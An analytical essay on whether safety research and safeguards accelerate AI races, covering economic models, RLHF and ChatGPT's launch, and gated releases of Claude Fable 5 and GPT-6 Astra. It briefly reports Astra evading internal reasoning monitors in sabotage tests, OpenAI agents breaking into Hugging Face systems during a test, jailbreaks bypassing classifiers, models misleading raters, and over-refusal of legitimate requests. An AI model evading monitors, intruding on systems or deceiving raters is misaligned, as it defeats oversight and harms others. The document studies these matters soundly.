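Competition can also encourage safety research when customers or regulators punish unsafe products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, and both they and the supplier can pay for more safety training.

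In the model, the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, but some of its extra sales are taken from the other agencies, so it gains more than the industry does. Suppose that five agencies sell moderately similar services and that doubling the training data halves the accident rate. If the agencies' own spending determines the level of safety, Tsoy's formulas imply that they use 53 per cent more safety data than would maximise their total profit.

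But more competition does not always increase safety, because it also lowers each agency's sales and profits, and so its gain from preventing accidents. Under the same assumptions, each agency uses 17 per cent less safety data when there are five agencies than when there are two. The supplier may also invest too little in safety training, because the training helps every agency but the supplier recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. If it has many customers, it may still invest enough to replace the agencies' own efforts.

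Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only ordinary errors that more training can reduce. An agency that gives bad advice suffers the consequences, but an AI company would bear little of the harm from a catastrophe. Tsoy's model is therefore a good reason to expect companies to compete on reliability, but it does little to show that they would compete to reduce the dangers that would justify pacing. It also leaves out release timing, so it can't show whether the extra safety would lead companies to release AI models sooner.

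### How strong is the pull of the race?

In Gan's main example, a company acting alone would accept one more month of delay only if it reduced cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083. Three companies acting together would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025, about a thirty-third as much. Gan estimates that most of this difference, and so most of the pressure to race, comes from the commercial prize, and the rest comes from companies ignoring part of the danger they create.

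In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent if arriving early no longer affected who won the prize. Under a common rule on pace, it would be 6 per cent. If the prize stayed but each company took full account of the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 per cent. The prize and the companies' neglect of this danger reinforce each other, so the share of the risk due to each depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44 per cent when Gan sets the risk of the original race at 25 per cent instead of 75.

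These percentages follow from assumptions and don't measure the motives of actual companies. Gan set the strength of the contest to match the speed assumed in the main example, so the prize was bound to play a large role. The lower figure shows that even the ranking of the two causes depends on how dangerous the technology is.

Doing more safety research does little to weaken either cause. If every company had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also set their pace. In this model, safety knowledge reduces the hazard but makes no level of capability completely safe, so it works more like a mitigation than like Fudenberg and Koh's rising threshold.

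Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the audits could reduce risk by leading companies to do more safety work or by making that work more productive, but they wouldn't change how much each company gains from speeding up.

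## Did learning from human feedback start the chatbot race?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main historical example of a safety result that may have sped up a race. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed it for language models, and the company used it to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. By the following February, Microsoft and Google had announced chatbots. Paul Christiano, who had led some of the research, was by then defending it against people who thought it had done more harm than good.

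### Ratings, reward model, training

First, people read several answers that a language model has given to the same request and rank them from best to worst. Researchers then use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

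1 ÷ (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance. In the last step, the language model answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalises the language model for moving too far from its starting point, because it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

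Christiano explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he never expected learning from human feedback to be enough to align AI. He thought the simplest plausible approach was to have people judge what a system does and train it on their judgements. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do serious damage. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might eventually fail. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start working on fixes for these problems. His manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human ratings from the start instead of simulated ones.

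### A small model that people preferred to a large one

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied learning from human feedback to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and called the results InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia. The contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked answers from the resulting models. They also judged the finished models on requests from customers whose data was not used in training.

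The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 received a carefully written prompt with examples. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

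The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the request, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. On a test of common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although its smallest version was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size. It produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had put helpfulness to the user first during training, and they wrote that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they followed harmful instructions.

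The extra training for the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than building larger ones, at least for the kinds of requests their customers made. They presented this as good news for safety, since companies are more likely to adopt an alignment method that is cheap and improves the product. But a method like that also gives a company a reason to launch the product.

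### The launch and the responses

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the quiet launch. Others bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days. By January it had about 100 million users, according to estimates in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

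Microsoft made a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and began building the technology into Office and its search engine, Bing. Google had its own chatbot model, LaMDA, but had not released it generally. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a public chatbot based on LaMDA. The journalist who interviewed Altman that January said Google had told its employees that the technology was too imperfect to release. If so, ChatGPT's success seems to have outweighed that caution within about ten weeks.

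Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. (Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, puts the decision in the summer.) Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. NDTV reported in 2026 that Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, said the company had held Claude back because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely.

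Both explanations come from Anthropic, which benefits from looking careful. But the 2023 document was written within a year of the decision, and it already mentions a wish not to speed up progress by demonstrating new capabilities. If it is accurate, Anthropic had both the method and a working chatbot and still chose to wait, so having the method did not make a launch inevitable. However, Anthropic waited only until a rival released a comparable product.

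### What made ChatGPT a success?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on Christiano's essay that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. That was an overstatement, because OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT on a model from its newer GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Christiano replied that this model was significantly more capable than GPT-3.

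Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk with ordinary people, and anybody could use it in a browser, while its earlier models were meant for software developers. The public also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. He believed that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed the progress eventually, probably when GPT-4 was released. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so on this view ChatGPT made the public notice less than four months earlier.

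The timing partly supports him. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), developers had been able to use early InstructGPT models since January 2021, and the models became the default a year later. Neither step drew anything like the response to ChatGPT. But developers may not have had models trained with the full method, which uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. According to commenters who cited OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002, one of the main models on offer in 2022, had learned by imitating the answers that people rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used the full method and came out only a few days before ChatGPT. The full method and the free chat interface therefore reached the public at almost the same time, and the dates alone can't show which mattered more.

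One commenter had informally tested text-davinci-002's conversation and found it unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was much better on launch day. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying to use. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 was real but modest. Even those comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF, since OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training too.

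The InstructGPT study offers a cleaner comparison, because it includes a version of GPT-3 that learned only from the contractors' sample answers. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to this version about 73 per cent of the time. This makes it hard to accept Christiano's claim that imitation works "nearly as well", at least in terms of how much people liked the answers. The result doesn't show that a slightly worse chatbot would have failed to attract the public.

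The timing of ChatGPT's release also mattered. According to a press report that Willison quotes, OpenAI changed course that November, after alternatives had failed to catch on internally and while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were causing a surge of activity in AI. John Schulman, one of ChatGPT's creators, expected it to gain a following but was surprised by its mainstream popularity. If its makers had thought RLHF was all that a mass-market chatbot still needed, they would probably have expected a larger audience.

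### A few days or several months?

Christiano's first defence is that the effect was small. In a footnote added well after he published the essay, he made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He estimated one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

Their starting points were closer than this suggests. Habryka thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, which Christiano first called unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all AI spending, including what large companies spent internally, which he put at $200–500 billion a year. Against that total, $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano could accept. Habryka's estimate of the speed-up was larger partly because he expected much of the new money to go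 directly into the pursuit of AGI, where he thought each dollar would speed up progress perhaps three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more.

These estimates are for the product, not the training method. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. On his figures, that would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks, if nobody else would have supplied it. Christiano's view that imitation would have had nearly the same effect implies a much smaller share. Neither had data that could narrow the range.

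A figure in weeks also doesn't measure everything that concerned Habryka. He worried that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into direct competition, that they would be less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and that regulation would be harder to pass with both of them committed to AI. One commenter replied that large companies often favour rules that burden smaller competitors, and that sudden progress might make the public keener on regulation. Christiano thought it might even be good for people to take notice of AI earlier. He also argued that if the method had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and investment would have grown more abruptly once they realised their mistake.

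### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano was sure that other researchers would have developed RLHF by the time it mattered commercially. He pointed to Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have avoided the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove a commercial obstacle. He added that the only other laboratory to build its own version since GPT-3 was Anthropic, which he did not count as independent because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

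Other companies' use of RLHF after 2022 doesn't show whether they would have adopted it without the safety researchers' work, because ChatGPT had by then given them all a reason to copy it. Their use does make it unlikely that the method would never have been developed otherwise. The safety researchers more plausibly brought it forward by months or years, and nobody has a good estimate of how many.

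The argument from replacement also reduces the credit that Christiano can claim, because if others would soon have developed RLHF, its safety benefits would have arrived soon too. He answered that starting early let researchers move on sooner to harder problems, but he conceded that this had gone less well than he had hoped. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to give interesting results on fairly small models, but the models needed to be about 100 times larger than he had thought. Most of the follow-up work had to wait for larger models, so researchers could have left RLHF to others in the meantime and concentrated on approaches that worked at small scale. He considered this the most compelling argument that the early work had achieved little.

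There is better evidence that RLHF was useful once models were large enough. Anthropic has said that several lines of its research would not have been possible without RLHF, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model partly on an AI system's judgements of whether the model's answers follow written principles. Anthropic sells models trained in this way, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but Constitutional AI does depend on RLHF technically, since it keeps the reward model and replaces some of the human raters.

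### Does the method hide deeper faults?

Critics also worry that RLHF teaches a model to please its raters. The training might then remove the symptoms that would have warned researchers of a deeper problem, and give companies a false sense of security.

OpenAI's own documents contain mild examples. ChatGPT was often too wordy, which OpenAI attributed partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. It also sometimes gave plausible but false answers, and the company said reinforcement learning had no source of truth for correcting them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told contractors to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise.

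Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with weak raters whose mistakes stronger raters can then find. RLHF therefore makes it easier to produce realistic cases of a model misleading its raters, the failure he most wanted to study. He also doubted that companies would look for deeper solutions without RLHF, because they could fix most of the same visible faults with cruder methods.

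So far the evidence fits both sides. The wordiness and hedging show that training on ratings can reward appearance over substance, as the critics feared, but OpenAI found these faults and published them at or before launch. A more serious fault that a model had learned to hide from its raters would not show up this way. Christiano treated whether models would learn to do this as an open empirical question, and thought the existing arguments could not justify anything like 90 per cent confidence that they would.

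### Technical spillover or deployment effect?

RLHF had little technical spillover by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, which concerns general capabilities. The training made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the model's original training data. OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the extra training was too small to teach it much that was new.

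Yet people preferred the result to a model more than a hundred times larger. A skilled user could get some of the improvement by writing a better prompt, but most people would never have tried. The method mainly let ordinary customers use more of the model's existing ability. That hardly affects results on capability tests, but it matters a great deal to a company deciding whether it has a product. Any effect on the race therefore probably came mostly through deployment.

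RLHF may have made ChatGPT attractive enough to sell, or it may have made OpenAI willing to release it. The launch announcement offers some support for the second explanation, because it lists "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" from RLHF among the release's safety mitigations. In the comments on Christiano's essay, one participant guessed that RLHF did more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, and that companies decide on releases largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. That would fit Dai's general argument about fixing visible problems. But the announcement doesn't show that OpenAI would have held ChatGPT back without RLHF.

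Microsoft's experience with Bing suggests that a company could release a chatbot without RLHF. Its new chatbot, also known as Sydney, soon became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka cited a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as proof that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter blamed poor training, pointing out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had used RLHF. If Gwern was right, Microsoft launched without RLHF even though it may have improved the product, as Habryka argued. A company that feels it is behind may therefore not wait to use the same safety method as its rival.

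RLHF probably made ChatGPT better and may have made OpenAI more willing to launch it, but the evidence doesn't show that it started the race on its own. The race also depended on a stronger base model, a free website and a company willing to go first. To measure RLHF's effect, OpenAI would have had to release the same base model, trained only on sample conversations, on the same website in the same month. The InstructGPT results suggest that people would have liked that model's answers less, but they don't show whether a hundred million people would have used it anyway or whether Google would still have responded with Bard.

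## Did new safeguards bring forward the releases of 2025 and 2026?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT a year before it published its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling models that may be dangerous. Anthropic published its own rules in September 2023, and both companies now cite their rules when they explain a launch. For recent releases, we can therefore compare the safeguards a company was waiting for with those it had at launch.

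Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are the most useful cases. Each time, the developer worried that people would misuse the model and gave new safeguards as a reason for releasing it. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who would want their launches to look like the result of careful work.

### Claude Opus 4 and its classifiers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally required the company to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Until May 2025, Anthropic released every model under ASL-2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from opportunistic thieves. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the next level, ASL-3, as suitable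 against sophisticated non-state attackers.

The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block those that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. More powerful classifiers look for attempts to get round the first set, and Anthropic exempts some users from the blocking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) had tested an early version on an older model. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but they raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to answer by about 24 per cent. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it could introduce ASL-3 at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

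Anthropic needed ASL-3 safeguards for any model it could not show to be well below the danger level. Evaluators found in safety tests that Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, according to a TIME article cited in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from the day of the launch. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model required ASL-3, but applied it anyway.

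Anthropic could release Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without waiting because it had started work on them early. It published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then prepared the safeguards for future models even though its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. The classifiers were ready when Opus 4 was, and Anthropic reported no delay.

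When a safeguard is ready on time, the record shows no delay, so it is hard to tell how the safeguard affected the release date. Without the classifiers, Anthropic could have waited, looked for better evidence that Opus 4 was harmless, or changed the rule. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, it did change another part of the rule, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic explained that few employees could manage such a theft, and that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. The explanation is reasonable, but the change shows that Anthropic could loosen its own release requirements a week before a launch.

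Anthropic has said that the RSP made it treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and that this pushed it to build them faster. By this account, planned launches sped up work on safeguards at least as much as the safeguards sped up launches.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a limited group of organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In the model's system card (a report on its abilities and safety tests), Anthropic wrote that it kept the model from the public because of the large increase in capabilities. The RSP did not require this, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes Anthropic's statement in the system card that the decision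 did not stem from the policy.

Anthropic set itself an informal condition in April, when it said it hoped to offer the same level of capability to all its users once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 9 June, nine weeks later, it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release" and launched Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguard sufficient to selling a public version.

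Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When one detects a risky request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic's early data showed this happening in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In the rest, customers got effectively the same performance as from Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic reserves for trusted partners. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses, without finding one, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test.

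Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. In the month before the launch, it also doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A company has little reason to do this unless the safeguards are holding up the launch, so the transfer is good evidence that they affected the release date.

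However, Anthropic did more in those nine weeks than add classifiers. It describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, which it sold at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. It still planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, then remove it until it had enough capacity to bring it back. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos Preview to the public at a price people would pay, perfect classifiers in April would not have eliminated the whole wait.

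The model had also existed for longer than nine weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, another LessWrong post, argues that some partners had access well before the April announcement, and that Anthropic therefore missed its own policy's deadline for publishing a discussion of the risks.

### Nineteen days off the market

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the models but couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws.

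Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws. It added in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases by the leading developers. But Anthropic also trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and also stops harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

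The cause of the wait is clearest in this case. Anthropic had already finished the model and put it on sale, so the wait was due to the government's order rather than unfinished training. Before the order ended, Anthropic produced and offered a new safeguard, a classifier. But it also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government may have cared more about these promises than about the classifier.

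The new classifier fixed a real fault if the government was right to worry, but if Anthropic was right that the technique exposed nothing dangerous, it helped remove an obstacle to release while hardly reducing the risk. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were very strong.

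### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and expanded the testing of its safeguards.

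OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and now believed its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for a release. The rollout started on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI did not say in either post when it would otherwise have launched Astra, so the delay may have been shorter or longer than 27 days. Part of the disruption came from OpenAI's separate decision to pause some of Astra's training for two weeks after other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

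OpenAI had trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of such requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that succeeded fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. If real attackers did no better than those in the tests, and each successful request did no more harm than before, attempts could rise nearly fivefold without increasing the total harm. But a successful request to Astra can do more harm, because it is better at finding and exploiting flaws.

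The comparison may also overstate Astra's improvement over earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that earlier models do badly on a similar test partly because their weaknesses shaped the prompts. However, that test leaves out the classifiers that OpenAI adds to the public product.

OpenAI also worried that Astra might do damage without a malicious user, so it added monitors that read the model's written reasoning and stop suspicious actions. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions in ordinary tests.

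Wei Dai worried mainly about faults that leaders can't see, but OpenAI knew about this fault, described it on launch day, and did not treat it as a reason to delay the release.

### What rivals did next

The table compares the three releases and includes one thing that a rival did or announced in the weeks after each.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer held back | Nothing, because the safeguards were ready | Mythos Preview, from the general public | Parts of Astra's development and release |
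| Safeguards it gave as a reason for release | ASL-3 classifiers and security | Broader classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model | Stronger refusals, misuse classifiers and monitoring of the model's actions |
| Length of the wait | No reported delay | Nine weeks, and later a 19-day suspension | 27 days from the first warning to the rollout |
| What stayed restricted | Help with chemical and biological weapons | Mythos 5, advanced cybersecurity and most biology and chemistry | The most advanced cybersecurity work |
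| A rival's next step | OpenAI outlined stronger biology safeguards in June 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 | Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public on 30 September 2026 |

None of these dates shows that a company was reacting to a rival. A company spends months training and testing a model, so a launch four weeks after a competitor's was probably in preparation long before it. The government also influenced the date of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first leading American model to pass through a government access process before release. Even if OpenAI urgently wanted to answer Fable 5, it may have had to wait for that approval.

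Google's decision is even harder to interpret. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced its most powerful model but limited who could use it. If Google had cared only about catching up with Astra, it would have had reason to sell the model to everyone. But competition may still explain why Google announced the model before it was willing to sell it widely.

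In June 2025, OpenAI said that its models were approaching its own High level for biology and described the safeguards it was strengthening, but it did not announce a launch. Anthropic says that some other companies have since introduced classifiers against biological weapons similar to those in ASL-3. Rivals may therefore copy a safeguard as well as hurry to match the product it accompanies. Showing that a rival hurried would require its launch plans from before and after the competitor's release, or testimony from someone who changed them.

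### What decided the release dates?

There are at least three ways to interpret these launches. The safeguard may have brought the release forward. The company might have released the model around then anyway, in which case the safeguard only made it safer. Or competition may have set the date, and the safeguards had to be good enough by then.

The evidence suggests that the classifiers brought forward the release of Fable 5. Anthropic had said publicly in April that it was waiting for better safeguards, and it moved staff to finish them. Customers complained about blocked requests, and the product was less attractive to businesses because a new rule required Anthropic to keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. It is hard to see why Anthropic would have accepted these drawbacks if it had been willing to sell the model without safeguards in June.

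Competition probably also influenced the date by making Anthropic hurry. Anthropic wrote that its goal was to bring advanced AI to as many users as possible, as quickly and safely as it could. A company under pressure assigns more people to a safeguard and accepts a cruder version, but may still refuse to launch until that version works. Without that pressure, it may leave a finished safeguard unused for months.

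The Fable 5 classifiers had a large effect on deployment, even if they brought the release date forward by only a few weeks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 earlier in June. Anthropic then offered nearly the same model to a customer base it put at hundreds of millions of people. Most of them have no wish to attack anybody, but the release still greatly increased exposure.

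Whether safety research brought Astra's release forward depends on the comparison. OpenAI would probably have released the model sooner if it had never tested it for dangerous cyber abilities. If it had found those abilities and had no way to protect against them, it would have had to keep waiting or break its own rules. Finding the abilities delayed the release, and the safeguards then ended the delay. Safety research as a whole may therefore have delayed Astra, even though each new safeguard on its own brought the release closer.

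Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing, so the safeguards probably affected the launch date. But OpenAI decided for itself when its protections were sufficient, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to decide this early. The record doesn't show whether a less eager company would have spent another month on Astra's weakness in monitoring.

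The evidence about Opus 4 is the weakest. The classifiers may have prevented a delay of several months, or Anthropic might have concluded after more testing that the model did not need them. In the second case, the classifiers made Opus 4 safer and saved only the time the extra tests would have taken.

### What happens to a gate that nobody can meet?

The first reading works only if companies keep to their conditions for release, and Anthropic loosened its own in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original RSP committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not introduce adequate safeguards before reaching the next danger level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid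 slowing development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents pausing development as a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

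Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. But if just one competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match that safeguard, not necessarily to delay.

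The second of these promises could reverse the effect in the hypothetical case, where one company's filter led its rival to cut its tests short. If every other leading company adopted a safeguard, Anthropic would have to catch up before releasing its next model. But a single careless competitor would free Anthropic from the promise, and Anthropic itself judges the evidence.

The difficulty of the safeguards seems to explain much of why Anthropic met the conditions for ASL-3 but dropped its pledge before reaching the higher levels. It had never fully defined those levels, but it expected some of their protections to be impossible for one company to achieve alone. As an example, it cites a report by the research institute RAND that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic thought that defining the higher levels to be easy to meet would go against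 the spirit of the policy.

It had also struggled to tell when a model had crossed a danger level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

This record suggests that a company is most likely to respect a release gate when it can meet the conditions at a manageable cost. Without the classifiers, Anthropic might therefore have eventually changed the rule instead of holding Opus 4 back indefinitely. An affordable safeguard can also preserve a gate. If ASL-3 had been far more expensive, Anthropic might have given up its pledge a year earlier and released Opus 4 with weaker protection.

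TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that after the change many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and some no longer trusted any AI company's safety promises. Later events only partly support their view. Six weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although the policy did not require it to. Five days earlier, it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

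A company can thus show restraint without a binding rule, but outsiders can't reliably predict how long that restraint will last. Even written rules can change at short notice. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic revised its danger level for new chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new version better reflected the threat it was worried about. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic fitted the rule to the model, and neither does the timing of the similar change before Opus 4. But any comparison between a model and the rule has to specify which version of the rule it uses.

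### The releases of autumn 2026

Several later releases followed the approach of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offering similar abilities with different limits to different customers. Anthropic did this again with version 5.2 of both models, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly.

On 30 October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as Astra, with no extra training, but refuses fewer sensitive questions. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, it refused 9.4 per cent of the questions and answered 78.3 per cent correctly, while Astra refused 29.2 per cent and answered 63.3 per cent correctly. The gap gives a rough idea of how much help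 legitimate researchers lose because the public version refuses more often.

The main extra safeguard here is customer vetting. An organisation has to show that it has a legitimate purpose and can control who uses the model. OpenAI did not widen the group of eligible organisations, so the release gave existing types of customer a more capable tool.

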